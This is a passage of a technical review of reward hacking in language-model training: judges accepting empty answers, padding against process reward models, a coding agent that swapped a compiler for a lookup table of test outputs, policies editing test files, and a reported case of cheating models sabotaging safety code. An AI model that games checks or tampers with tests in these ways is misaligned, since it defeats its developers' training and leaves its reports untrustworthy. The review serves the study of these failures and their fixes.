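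These judges date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates may not apply to newer ones, though the causes are more likely to. When Zhao and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge's false acceptances on GSM8K fell from 87.6% to zero. A plausible explanation is that a judge that can see the question solves it, finds that its own answer matches the reference, and accepts the response even though it contains no answer. This would also explain why having the judge reason first and vote over five attempts made things worse on easy problems, raising the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge's rate on GSM8K from 12.8% to 87.6%. Removing the question helped less on open-ended reasoning questions, where the larger judge's rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1% and where a judge often needs the question.

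Targeted training worked better. Zhao and colleagues cut 20,000 model-written solutions off after the first sentence, labelled the fragments as wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary examples. The judge trained on this data, Master-RM, almost never accepted the empty responses, and it matched GPT-4o in its agreement with human graders.

### Rule-based checkers and hybrids

A rule-based checker, the kind behind a success reward, gives no reward for an answer that is only a colon. Its usual mistake is to reject right answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three popular checkers for mathematics. More than 99% of the answers they accepted were right, but they rejected 14% of right answers on average, sometimes over differences as small as "180 minutes" in place of "3 hours". They also rejected more right answers from stronger models, which solve problems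 whose answers are harder to match by rule.

Checkers do accept some wrong answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, mentions one that accepts answers off by one whenever the reference is 10,000 or more. A policy has little to gain from exploiting this, because it must nearly solve the problem first.

Huang and colleagues used a small language model as a judge to recheck the answers that the rules had rejected. With an off-the-shelf judge of 1.5 billion parameters, the trained policy's average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 55.0% to 57.3%. Fine-tuning made the judge more accurate on a fixed set of answers, but when they trained another policy with it, the training reward jumped at around iteration 450 while GPT-4o's scores for the same policy fell. The policy had learned to answer with a single "{" or with long gibberish. Such a hybrid accepts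 an answer if either the rules or the judge accepts it, so the precision of the rules offers no protection once a policy finds a flaw in the judge.

The off-the-shelf judge had similar flaws, and in a separate test it accepted 23.6% of answers made of empty symbols. The policy never exploited these flaws, and Huang and colleagues suspect that it wasn't strong enough to. They also trained a policy with xVerify, a verifier that outputs its verdict without writing out any reasoning. xVerify's rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout, perhaps because it produced no reasoning that could be influenced by the answer.

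Published error rates for judges need careful interpretation because they depend heavily on the test. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen model accepted two thirds of the empty responses in Zhao's test but only 1.2% of Huang's attack answers on average. The two groups used different prompts and attacks. Developers cannot always avoid judges. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) reports that a strong model-based verifier becomes highly important when the answers to training problems are hard to verify.

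### How a 2% error rate grows

How much a false acceptance matters depends on whether the policy can learn to cause it. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse the case where it can't, because the checker's errors are random. Let $J$ be the share of right answers that the checker accepts minus the share of wrong answers that it accepts, and let $p$ be the share of the policy's answers that are wrong. For GRPO, a common training algorithm that compares each answer's reward with the average for several answers to the same question, they derive

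$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma(p)$ the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything except $J$ is positive, so if the checker does better than chance, wrong answers die out. Random errors only slow this down. A checker that accepts every right answer and a random 2% of wrong ones has $J = 0.98$ and would teach almost as fast as a perfect one. In their experiments on programming tasks, accuracy rose when $J$ was positive and fell when it was negative, as predicted. Over a fixed amount of training, slower learning can still mean lower final accuracy, as Gupta and Joshi point out.

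Now suppose that the 2% comes from one trick that the policy can repeat, such as an opening phrase that the checker always accepts. Out of 1,000 answers, 10 use the trick and are wrong. The other 990 are honest attempts, half of them right. The checker therefore accepts 10 of the 505 wrong answers, or about 2%. An honest attempt earns an average reward of 0.5, while the trick earns 1. If each round of training scales the probability of each approach in proportion to its average reward, and the policy gets no better at honest attempts, the odds of the trick double every round.

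| Round | Answers using the trick | Answers accepted | Answers actually right | Share of wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 50.5% | 49.5% | 2% |
| 3 | 7.5% | 53.7% | 46.3% | 14% |
| 5 | 24.4% | 62.2% | 37.8% | 39% |
| 7 | 56.4% | 78.2% | 21.8% | 72% |
| 10 | 91.2% | 95.6% | 4.4% | 95% |

The checker is the same in every row, but its error rate climbs from 2% to 95% because the policy writes more and more of the answers that the checker misjudges. $J$ stays positive throughout, so a developer who assumed random errors would have expected steady improvement. Capping the reward at 1 doesn't help, because it limits the reward for each trick answer but not how many the policy writes.

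This example is pessimistic because it assumes that honest attempts never improve. If honest attempts were right 90% of the time, the odds of the trick would grow by only 11% a round, and it would need about 44 rounds instead of 7 to account for half of all answers. In the original example, a trick that worked only half the time would be rewarded no more often than an honest attempt, so it wouldn't spread.

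Gupta and Joshi's review summarises controlled arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues in which a trigger made the checker accept wrong answers. When the trigger was the word "python", the policy's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a clean checker. When it was the opening word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The policy did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. Chance also matters, because the policy has to come across the trick before it can exploit it. In another study in the review, 5 of 10 otherwise identical runs with a language-model judge collapsed on MATH, mostly into empty answers.

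### Right answers that should not count

A perfect checker would prevent all of the failures above, but it would still reward a right answer that the policy reached by bad reasoning. A policy that simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets 1/4 and full marks. Cobbe and colleagues acknowledge that their labels have this problem. Oddly, a learned scorer can sometimes do better than its own labels here. In one of their hand-picked examples, the verifier gave a low score to a solution with faulty reasoning and a correct final answer. (How often outcome-trained policies reason badly is a question for the comparison with process rewards.)

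Gupta and Joshi describe a clearer case of a policy exploiting this gap. In a logic benchmark, models had to infer a general rule from examples, but the checker tested only the labels that the rule assigned. Trained models learned to list the labels one by one without finding any rule, and one did so on up to 74% of the hard tasks. Even formal proof has this limit, since a proof checker such as Lean verifies only that a proof establishes the formal statement, which may not express the intended problem.

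A final-answer check also overlooks repetition. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a run that trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with both step scores from a process reward model and a reward for correct final answers. Until step 360, wrong solutions were longer and more repetitive than right ones, and training remained stable. At step 361, some long and highly repetitive solutions began to reach the right answer, so the checker passed them. By step 365, accuracy and reward had collapsed. Each step was a single gradient update on 512 solutions.

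Cheng and colleagues tried giving these solutions a reward of zero, but the policy learned to repeat itself in ways that their repetition measure missed. They blame the collapse on the falsely rewarded solutions, which is plausible given the timing but hard to establish from this run. They had doubled the step scores in the run, which used a variant of their method of training on a solution's lowest step score. Only about a tenth of the problems had reference answers. The process reward model didn't score the repetition as a fault either. A run with final-answer rewards alone might have collapsed more slowly, or not at all.

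### Programs that pass the tests

Tests check a program exactly, but only on the cases they include. Gupta and Joshi cite an automated attack on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real software bugs. The attack found a wrong patch that passed the tests for 28.5% of the sampled tasks.

*SpecBench* (Bingchen Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how much coding agents exploit such gaps. Its 30 tasks range from a small file parser to an entire operating system kernel. Agents could see a specification and a set of tests, each covering one feature. A hidden set tested the same features in combination and added no new requirements. In almost every case, agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but their results on the hidden tests varied widely.

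In the most extreme case, an agent built on GPT-5.2-Codex was supposed to write a compiler. Instead, it ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table and looked them up. This passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same search, the agent had written a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search kept the lookup table because it scored higher on the visible tests. Cobbe's verifier failed in much the same way after 400 samples, but the compiler's score came from real tests, not a learned model.

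Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, an agent wrote separate code for each feature, and the pieces didn't work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Bingchen Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap between visible and hidden results as reward hacking, which seems too broad. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, argue that ordinary mistakes can produce the same gap, and count a program as cheating only if there is evidence of an exploit, such as copied test values. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Adding tests that combined features reduced the gap on the database task from 35 points to 9. On the compiler task, where combining features is much harder, the gap grew by 25 points.

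Incomplete tests don't always harm training. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, unit tests that accepted some wrong programs inflated the training reward but left accuracy on held-out problems almost unchanged.

### Learning to cheat

A policy that can edit the tests can pass them without finding a gap in them. To study this, Khalifa and colleagues built a small environment where the policy receives a number puzzle in one file and the code that checks its solution in another, and can edit both. The policy earns a reward if the check passes, and the researchers separately record whether it solved the original puzzle.

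Only two of eight open models learned to cheat when trained directly with reinforcement learning. The researchers then fine-tuned the others on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's stronger o4-mini before giving them the same training. They had kept only solutions that passed the check, as developers commonly do, but about 1.2% of these showed cheating because o4-mini had sometimes cheated when it couldn't solve a puzzle. That was enough to make one 7-billion-parameter model cheat on over 96% of puzzles. Susceptibility varied widely, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model hardly cheated at all after the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

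The cheating also spread to other tasks. On HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, a language-model monitor flagged 38% of the same 7-billion-parameter model's passing solutions as cheating, up from 3%. According to Khalifa and colleagues, a November 2025 study found that Claude models that had learned to cheat in Anthropic's production coding environments later misbehaved in unrelated settings, including by sabotaging safety-related code.

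There is some evidence from larger models that reinforcement learning encourages cheating. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared DeepSeek-V3 with R1-Zero, a sibling trained with reinforcement learning, on the same tasks. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes 0.6% of the time and R1-Zero 13.9%. The survey calls this result suggestive because it covers a single model family, and it warns against pooling cheating rates from different tests. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) found that nearly every recent coding model tried to obtain the answers to hard tasks instead of working them out.

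Khalifa and colleagues tested several remedies on their most susceptible model. Telling the policy not to modify the tests reduced cheating, but the policy also solved fewer puzzles, and with a stricter wording it solved none. Penalizing tampering did less harm and required only comparing the files before and after. Removing the cheating examples before fine-tuning worked best. The policy hardly cheated and solved about 78% of the puzzles, more than under any other remedy. This requires checking the examples against the true answers, but only once, before training starts.

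## How step scores are combined, and what that lets a policy exploit

Step scores can catch faulty reasoning behind a right answer and give a signal on problems the policy never solves, but a developer has to combine them before an optimiser can use them. The method of combining them, called the aggregation rule, can let the policy exploit the reward even when the PRM judges most individual steps correctly.

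### One padded solution under four rules

Suppose a solution has four steps with scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, because the last one contains a mistake. The policy then appends four steps of padding, such as restating the question or announcing that the work is done, and each of them scores 0.95. (The numbers are made up.)

| Rule | Four steps | With four padding steps | Effect of still more padding |
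|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 3.0 | 6.8 | keeps rising without limit |
| Mean | 0.75 | 0.85 | approaches 0.95 |
| Minimum | 0.3 | 0.3 | never rises |
| Last step | 0.3 | 0.95 | none |

The sum rises by the total score of the padding, so even bad padding helps as long as its scores are positive. Four steps at 0.1 would still add 0.4. The mean is harder to inflate. If the $k$ original steps average $\bar r$ and the $m$ padding steps average $\bar p$, the mean changes by

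$$\frac{k\bar r + m\bar p}{k+m} - \bar r = \frac{m}{k+m}\,(\bar p - \bar r)$$

which here is $\tfrac{4}{8}\times 0.20 = 0.10$. Padding therefore raises the mean only if it scores better than the solution it is added to, and weak solutions gain the most. A solution whose steps averaged 0.97 would lose from the same padding.

Under the last-step rule, a high-scoring final step completely hides the mistake. How easily that happens depends on what the PRM's step scores reflect. If they reflect whether the whole solution is correct so far, every step after a mistake should score low, and using the last step is about as safe as using the minimum. If they reflect only whether each step is good in itself, the padding will score well. Shihab and colleagues measured how often extra steps raise the scores of fixed PRMs, but only training runs can show whether a policy learns to add them.

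Appending steps cannot raise the minimum, because a PRM usually scores steps from left to right, so the earlier scores are already fixed. But if the policy inserts or rewrites a step before the mistake, the PRM scores the later steps in a new context, and the 0.3 might become 0.6 with the mistake still there. Using the minimum also encourages the policy to write fewer steps, since each extra step is another chance of a low score. Leaving out the fourth step would raise the minimum from 0.3 to 0.9, although the solution might then have no answer.

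### A policy that learned to pad

In October 2024, Jiaxuan Gao and colleagues published a clear case of padding when step scores are summed. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct with PPO and tested it on MATH. A correct answer earned a reward of 5, and the PRM could add up to 1 for each step. The table gives accuracy under greedy decoding, where the model always chooses its most likely next token, and under sampling.

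| Reward | Greedy | Sampled |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.9% | 16.8% |
| Success reward | 30.6% | 27.1% |
| Success reward + outcome reward model | 30.6% | 27.1% |
| Success reward + PRM, after one epoch | 11.2% | 14.7% |
| Success reward + PRM with Clip | 30.3% | 28.4% |
| Success reward + PRM with Delta | 30.7% | 28.0% |
| Success reward + PRM with both | 31.4% | 28.2% |

Adding the PRM cut greedy accuracy to less than half its starting level after one pass through the data, while the solutions grew longer and had more steps.

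One problem asked for the tenth term of the sequence 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35. The trained policy began with steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Establish formula", which contain no mathematics but scored 0.96 or more. Later steps consisted of the word "nothing" or an emoji and scored between 0.12 and 0.20. The whole solution earned 146.42. Since no step can earn more than 1, it must have had well over a hundred steps, and about six high-scoring padding steps were worth more than a right answer. The PRM gave the emptiest steps low scores, but they still raised the total because the scores were summed.

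Several standard remedies were inadequate. Normalising the step scores delayed the damage, but accuracy still fell from 29.7% after two epochs to 12.4% after five. Gao and colleagues also padded existing solutions with nonsense steps, a repeated middle step or a repeated last sentence. Deducting a fixed amount for each step still left many of the padded versions with higher returns than the originals. Taking the mean of the step scores instead of the sum failed once the last sentence was repeated often enough. Repeating a sentence raises the mean whenever that sentence scores above the solution's average.

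### Clip and Delta

The two fixes in the table limit what a solution can earn in total. Clip subtracts a threshold $\eta$ from each score and removes anything positive:

$$r^{\text{Clip}}_k = \min(r_k - \eta,\ 0)$$

No step can then earn anything, and a policy can only avoid losses. Delta subtracts the next step's score from the current one. For a solution with $K$ steps,

$$r^{\text{Delta}}_k = \begin{cases} r_k - r_{k+1} & k < K-1\\ r_k & k = K-1\\ 0 & k = K\end{cases}$$

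The last step gets nothing because the success reward already covers it. When the rewards are added up, each subtracted score cancels against the next term:

$$(r_1 - r_2) + (r_2 - r_3) + \dots + (r_{K-2} - r_{K-1}) + r_{K-1} = r_1$$

The total is the first step's score, no matter how many steps follow. The next table applies both fixes to the padded solution from the start of this section, with $\eta = 0.9$. A step's return is the sum of the rewards from that step on, and it determines how strongly training reinforces the step.

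| Step | PRM score | Clip | Delta | Return under Delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 4 (mistake) | 0.30 | −0.60 | −0.65 | 0.30 |
| 5 (padding) | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 |
| 6 (padding) | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 |
| 7 (padding) | 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 8 (padding) | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 6.80 | −0.60 | 0.90 | |

Without the padding, the totals would be 3.00, −0.60 and 0.90, so neither fix rewards padding. Clip also penalizes the emptiest padding, since a step with a score of 0.12 would lower the total by 0.78.

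Both fixes prevented the collapse, but with them in place the PRM improved accuracy only slightly. Gao and colleagues tried the fixes together on six models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. Compared with the success reward alone, this raised MATH accuracy by an average of 0.4 points with greedy decoding and 1.2 points with sampling, and one model's greedy accuracy fell slightly. Differences this small are hard to distinguish from ordinary variation between training runs.

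### Why Delta still changes what the policy prefers

Delta looks very much like potential-based reward shaping, an older way of adding dense rewards to a sparse one. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that adding a term of the form

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

never changes which policies are optimal. Here $s$ and $s'$ are the states before and after an action, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\Phi$, the potential, can be any function of the state. To apply this to a PRM, let $\gamma = 1$ and let $\Phi$ be the score of the solution so far, with a value of zero at the start and after the end. Each step then earns its own score minus the previous one. The return from step $k$ onwards is $-r_{k-1}$, which was already settled before the policy chose step $k$. The extra reward therefore cannot make one choice of step better than another, though it may help the policy learn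 faster.

Delta subtracts the next score instead of the previous one, so the return from step $k$ is $r_k$, the step's own score. This lets the PRM steer the policy toward well-scored steps, but the 1999 guarantee no longer applies. A useless step with a high score still has a high return, as the padding in the table shows. The policy also has a slight incentive to delay finishing, because a final step receives nothing from the PRM, while a padding step in its place receives its own score. Delta caps this incentive at one point at each step, regardless of how many padding steps follow. With a right answer worth five points, this cap was evidently enough to keep training stable.

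The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) warns that every added shaping term gives the policy something new to exploit. The warning applies to Delta, but it is too strong for potential-based terms, which leave the best policy unchanged.

### Scoring a solution by its worst step

When developers use a PRM for best-of-n selection, they often rank solutions by their lowest step score, whereas reinforcement learning normally adds the scores. Cheng and colleagues thought this mismatch was the main cause of reward hacking with PRMs, and their method, PURE, trains on an approximate minimum of the step scores.

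One solution from their training runs shows the problem with summing step scores. The first three of its nine steps only discuss how to proceed. Their PRM gives negative scores to steps it classifies as wrong. The last column applies PURE's formula to the scores, at the setting used in training.

| Step | PRM score | Return under the sum | Return under PURE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (planning) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.66 |
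| 2 (planning) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.66 |
| 3 (planning) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.66 |
| 4 (solving) | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.66 |
| 5 (solving) | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.66 |
| 6 (solving) | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.58 |
| 7 (solving) | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.58 |
| 8 (solving) | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.01 |
| 9 (solving) | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.01 |

When step scores are summed, the planning steps have large positive returns even though the solution fails. Step 4 is good, but the mistakes after it make its return negative. Training therefore makes planning more likely and solving less likely, until the policy only plans. When asked to compute a trigonometric expression, one such policy wrote seven steps describing which identities to use. It wrote in the last step that adding the results would give the final value, but it never calculated any number.

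With the minimum, every step up to the worst one shares the blame. If the worst step is $w$, the return is

$$G_t = \begin{cases}\min(r_t,\dots,r_n) & t \le w\\ 0 & t > w\end{cases}$$

Cheng and colleagues get close to this without changing the training algorithm. They replace each step's reward with

$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

and let the usual code add up the results. The fraction is a weight that is largest for the lowest score. As the temperature $T$ approaches zero, the worst step gets all the weight, and the sum of future rewards becomes the return defined above. They used $T = 0.1$, which did better than 0.01 or 1.

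They trained three models on about 8,000 problems. With summed scores, training collapsed at step 25, whether or not they added success rewards. By step 80, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks had fallen from 39.5% before training to about 30%. With the minimum step score, a policy trained on step scores reached the same accuracy on MATH-500 as one trained on success rewards in about 30% as many training steps. Average accuracy on the five benchmarks was as follows.

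| Base model | Before training | Success rewards only | Step scores only | Step scores, plus success rewards on 10% of problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |

Training on step scores alone uses no answer key, so matching the success reward is a strong result. But the figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, and every run on step scores alone eventually led to reward hacking. In the run that Cheng and colleagues plot, the reward rose at training step 270 while accuracy fell sharply. A developer without known answers would have had trouble telling when to stop training.

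### Too few steps instead of too many

The policies that hacked the minimum wrote "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday.", or nothing at all, rather than padding their answers. A PRM that reads from left to right scores such a line as the opening of a solution, without access to what follows, and the line contains no mistake. Leaving steps out can raise the minimum, and an empty answer is the extreme case. Cheng and colleagues consider this hack inevitable when a policy trains only on this kind of PRM.

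Another of their policies learned to write everything as a single step. The cause was the baseline, an average reward that the algorithm subtracts so that it reinforces only better-than-average answers. In one version, they subtracted the average reward per step at every step, so a ten-step answer lost ten times as much as a one-step answer. Because their software used blank lines to separate steps, the policy stopped writing blank lines. They solved this by subtracting the baseline at each token instead and scaling it by the maximum answer length.

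*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reports the same two hacks with other PRMs. A policy trained on an ordinary supervised PRM ended up giving trivial answers, while one trained on a PRM that had learned without step labels wrote a single step and stopped. When the researchers used the unsupervised PRM's labels to train another PRM in the ordinary way, the policy trained on that PRM put its full solution into one long step. The labels themselves, and not only the PRM's training method, therefore seem to influence which hack appears.

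In *ScalePRM* (2025), the exploit also changed with the reward rule. When the average step score made up 40% of the reward, policies split simple operations into many small steps. One solution grew from 19 steps to 39 between training steps 80 and 270, with basic additions spread over several lines. Extra correct steps raise the average. If two steps are wrong, going from 19 steps to 39 raises the share of correct steps from 89% to 95%. Policies trained with an existing method called Global Step-Reward collapsed to single-step solutions when it included no penalty related to the number of steps. With a third design, which placed no constraints on format, policies appended extra solutions.

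Cheng and colleagues suggest that generative PRMs, which write out an assessment before scoring, might detect empty or repetitive answers. *ScalePRM* gives some reason to doubt this, since its reasoning PRM found only a few of the wrong steps in long solutions.

### What a few known answers change

The last column of the results table adds success rewards on a random tenth of the problems, about 800 in all. An empty answer earns nothing from the check on those problems, and the policy has no way to tell which ones they are. Training then stayed about as stable as with success rewards alone. (It still collapsed in the run with doubled step scores, after the checker began to accept repetitive answers.)

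The gain in accuracy is less certain than the gain in stability. The best average, 53.3%, depends heavily on AMC23, a set of only 40 problems. The model trained with the mixed reward scored 82.5% there, compared with 60.0% when trained with either kind of reward alone. Without AMC23, the same base model averages 46.0% with the mixture, 45.4% with step scores and 45.3% with success rewards. On the other two base models, the mixture still leads step scores by about 2.5 points, so mixing probably does improve accuracy, but by less than the best result suggests.

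### Why DeepSeek dropped process reward models

The best-known argument against training on step scores comes from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's report on a widely used reasoning model. The report lists PRMs among the company's unsuccessful attempts and gives three reasons. First, steps in general reasoning are hard to define. Second, judging whether a step is correct is hard, because automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Third, a learned PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it takes computing power and complicates the process. DeepSeek found PRMs good at reranking answers and guiding searches, but not worth the overhead in large-scale reinforcement learning.

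This is weaker evidence against step scores than it may seem. The account gives no measurements from the PRM runs and explicitly leaves open that the approach could work. DeepSeek also refused to use learned outcome reward models for reasoning tasks, for the same reason. It chose exact checks over learned scorers of any kind, which has little bearing on whether to score an answer once or step by step. For general prompts, where no exact check exists, DeepSeek used a preference reward model, but only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

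Success rewards also set a high standard for any alternative. They raised the accuracy of R1-Zero, which trained on rule-based rewards alone, from 15.6% to 77.9% on a 2024 mathematics competition. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, at least ten times as long as any of PURE's runs. Fixes that delay hacking by a few hundred steps may not be enough for a run that long.

### Step scores from outcome labels

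DeepSeek's third objection applies mainly to a PRM that stays fixed while the policy changes. In PRIME, the method of Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, the PRM keeps learning throughout the run and needs no step labels. It builds on an idea from *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024). The PRM is itself a language model, $\pi_\phi$, and the reward for token $y_t$ compares it with a fixed reference model:

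$$r_\phi(y_t) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_t\mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid y_{<t})}$$

With $\beta = 0.05$, the value used in PRIME, a token that $\pi_\phi$ finds twice as likely as the reference model does earns about 0.035. A token that both find equally likely earns nothing. Added together, the token rewards give a score for the whole answer:

$$\sum_t r_\phi(y_t) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

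As with an outcome reward model, training fits this total to a single label for whether the final answer was right. The token rewards are a by-product of this training, so researchers call them implicit process rewards. In the 2024 experiments, adding labels for individual steps did not improve results further.

Padding therefore raises the sum only if it makes $\pi_\phi$ score the whole answer as more like a correct one. A policy might still find such padding, but its wrong answers then become training examples labeled "wrong" at the next update. Cui and colleagues compared fixed and updated PRMs. At first, the fixed PRM distinguished right answers from wrong ones with high accuracy, but its accuracy gradually fell as the policy changed, while the accuracy of the updated PRMs rose.

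After 240 training steps, PRIME's policy averaged 41.0% on seven mathematics and coding benchmarks, compared with 36.9% for a policy trained on success rewards alone. PRIME reached the same training reward in 40% of the steps, although each step took 28% longer by the paper's timings. Because both the policy and the PRM learn from success rewards throughout, PRIME doesn't show that step scores can replace an answer key. Its advantage is also smaller against a policy that Cheng and colleagues trained from the same base model on success rewards alone. On the five benchmarks they used, PRIME's final model averages 48.9% and their policy averages 48.3%.

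*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) extends the idea to agents. It scores each action by how much more likely the trained policy is to take it than the reference policy, which avoids training a separate PRM. It uses the scores to select among attempts, estimate uncertainty and locate the cause of failures. None of these uses involves training a policy on the scores, so they only weakly test whether the scores can be exploited.

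### Limiting step scores in recent training recipes

Step scores are especially attractive for agents, whose tasks can take many actions before any result appears. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) trained a video-editing agent with a judge that scored each turn. With a fixed weight on these scores, the agent kept calling tools to gather evidence but often stopped before producing a final result. After update 30, the process reward rose while the outcome reward fell, much as Cheng's policies learned to plan without solving. When the researchers instead lowered the weight to zero between updates 20 and 30, they reduced the hacking. The agent then averaged 0.568 on three types of task, compared with 0.559 for training on outcomes alone. The step scores added little to the final result, although the agent reasoned at greater length and reflected more often than with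 a fixed weight.

*Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) takes part of its reward from a language-model judge that looks for good working habits, such as repeatedly fixing and retesting a program. An agent could satisfy the judge by running the same test command several times, so the paper adds rule-based checks that score each action −1 for behaviour such as needless repetition and 0 otherwise. As with Clip, these checks never give a positive score, so the agent cannot accumulate reward from them.

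Padding can also appear when the process reward scores critiques rather than solution steps. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model learned to write critiques of answers and earned a process reward for matching human critiques. When the reward measured only how many of the human points the model covered, it wrote far too many critiques, since an extra one could never lower the reward. The researchers switched to a measure that also penalized surplus critiques. Late in training, the model began repeating identical critiques, and the process reward rose while the outcome reward fell. The researchers then told the judge to check for repetition first.

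*PAPO* (2026) describes a similar collapse without any step scores. The paper calls its scorer a PRM, but it gives one rubric-based score to the whole answer. Accuracy rose to 44.0% over the first 300 training steps. The answers then became much longer, because wordy ones scored better, and after step 600 accuracy fell from 29.6% to 2.4% within 100 steps. Evidently, a policy can learn to pad whenever longer answers score higher, even without step scores. To prevent this, PAPO applies the rubric score only to correct answers and compares them only with one another, so a long wrong answer gains nothing from it.

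## Stress tests of process reward models

Policies trained against a PRM learned to exploit it with padding and empty answers, sometimes after hundreds of steps. Three studies from 2026 test PRMs to find such weaknesses before training starts. Like the work on outcome reward models, they use fixed edits, automatic search and trial training runs. All three test open PRMs of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems.

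### Edits that leave the final answer alone

Shihab and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model write five solutions to each of 1,000 problems from GSM8K, MATH-500 and PRMBench. In half of the solutions, the same model then inserted an error near the middle and carried it through to a wrong final answer. The researchers tested three edits on the 4,687 solutions that remained after filtering.

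One example computes a = 2 × 3 = 6, then b = 5 − 1 = 4, then a + b = 10. Step inflation adds steps that only restate earlier ones, such as a reminder that a has a value. Reordering moves steps that don't depend on each other, so b is computed before a. Confidence injection opens steps with phrases like "Clearly" or "By definition". The answer is still 10 in every version, so a change in the PRM's score would not reflect a change in correctness.

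They measure the damage in two ways. Let $S(x)$ be the PRM's score for a solution $x$, let $\tilde x$ be the edited version, and let $Y$ be 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The loss of correlation with correctness is

$$\Delta\rho = \rho\big(S(x),Y\big)-\rho\big(S(\tilde x),Y\big)$$

where $\rho$ is the Pearson correlation across all solutions. The score-inflation rate is the share of solutions with $S(\tilde x) > 1.1\,S(x)$, a rise of more than 10%.

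A PRM can do badly on one of the two measures, correlation and change in average score, and well on the other. If added steps raised every score by the same amount, the correlation would not change, but a policy could still earn more reward by padding its solutions. If reordering steps made right and wrong solutions swap scores, the correlation would fall while the average score stayed the same.

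| Scorer | Correlation before | Lost to added steps | Lost to reordering | Inflated by added steps | Inflated by reordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 0.381 | 0.128 | 0.152 | 22.4% | 32.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 0.434 | 0.089 | 0.035 | 47.6% | 21.5% |
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM | 0.412 | 0.048 | 0.115 | 11.8% | 30.2% |
| DeepSeek-Math-PRM | 0.395 | 0.093 | 0.049 | 38.8% | 15.1% |
| RLHFlow-PRM | 0.100 | −0.059 | −0.014 | 1.9% | 1.4% |
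| Llama-3-8B as critic | 0.340 | 0.010 | 0.014 | – | – |

Reordering reduced Math-Shepherd's correlation by two fifths, while Qwen's PRM was more sensitive to added steps. Confident phrases changed no PRM's correlation by more than 0.020, but they inflated 13.9% of the Qwen PRM's scores. That PRM had both the highest correlation on unedited solutions and the highest inflation rate, so a good result on ordinary solutions does not guarantee robustness. The RLHFlow model looks robust mainly because its scores were only weakly related to correctness even before the solutions were edited.

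The critic in the last row, used as a control, is an ordinary language model that reads the whole solution and answers 1 or 0. Its small losses suggest that the edits did not make the solutions much harder to follow. A yes-or-no verdict is also harder to shift than a continuous score, and the critic started with a lower correlation than four of the five PRMs. Shihab and colleagues don't recommend replacing PRMs with critics on this evidence.

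The 47.6% is hard to interpret. Inflation is measured as a relative increase, so a rise from 0.05 to 0.06 counts, but a solution already at 0.95 cannot rise by 10%. The rate also combines correct and incorrect solutions. Most importantly, the study takes the mean of the step scores for every PRM, and padding a solution with extra steps can raise the mean. The minimum would suit the Qwen PRM better, because it was trained to find the first error, and the minimum is much harder to raise by adding steps.

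### Noise, or a bonus for wrong solutions

Shihab and colleagues explain the effect of reordering with a short theorem. Suppose an edit adds a random error $\eta$ to each score, with mean zero and no relation to either the original score or correctness. The new correlation is then

$$\rho(S+\eta,\,Y)=\rho(S,Y)\,\frac{\sigma_S}{\sqrt{\sigma_S^2+\sigma_\eta^2}}$$

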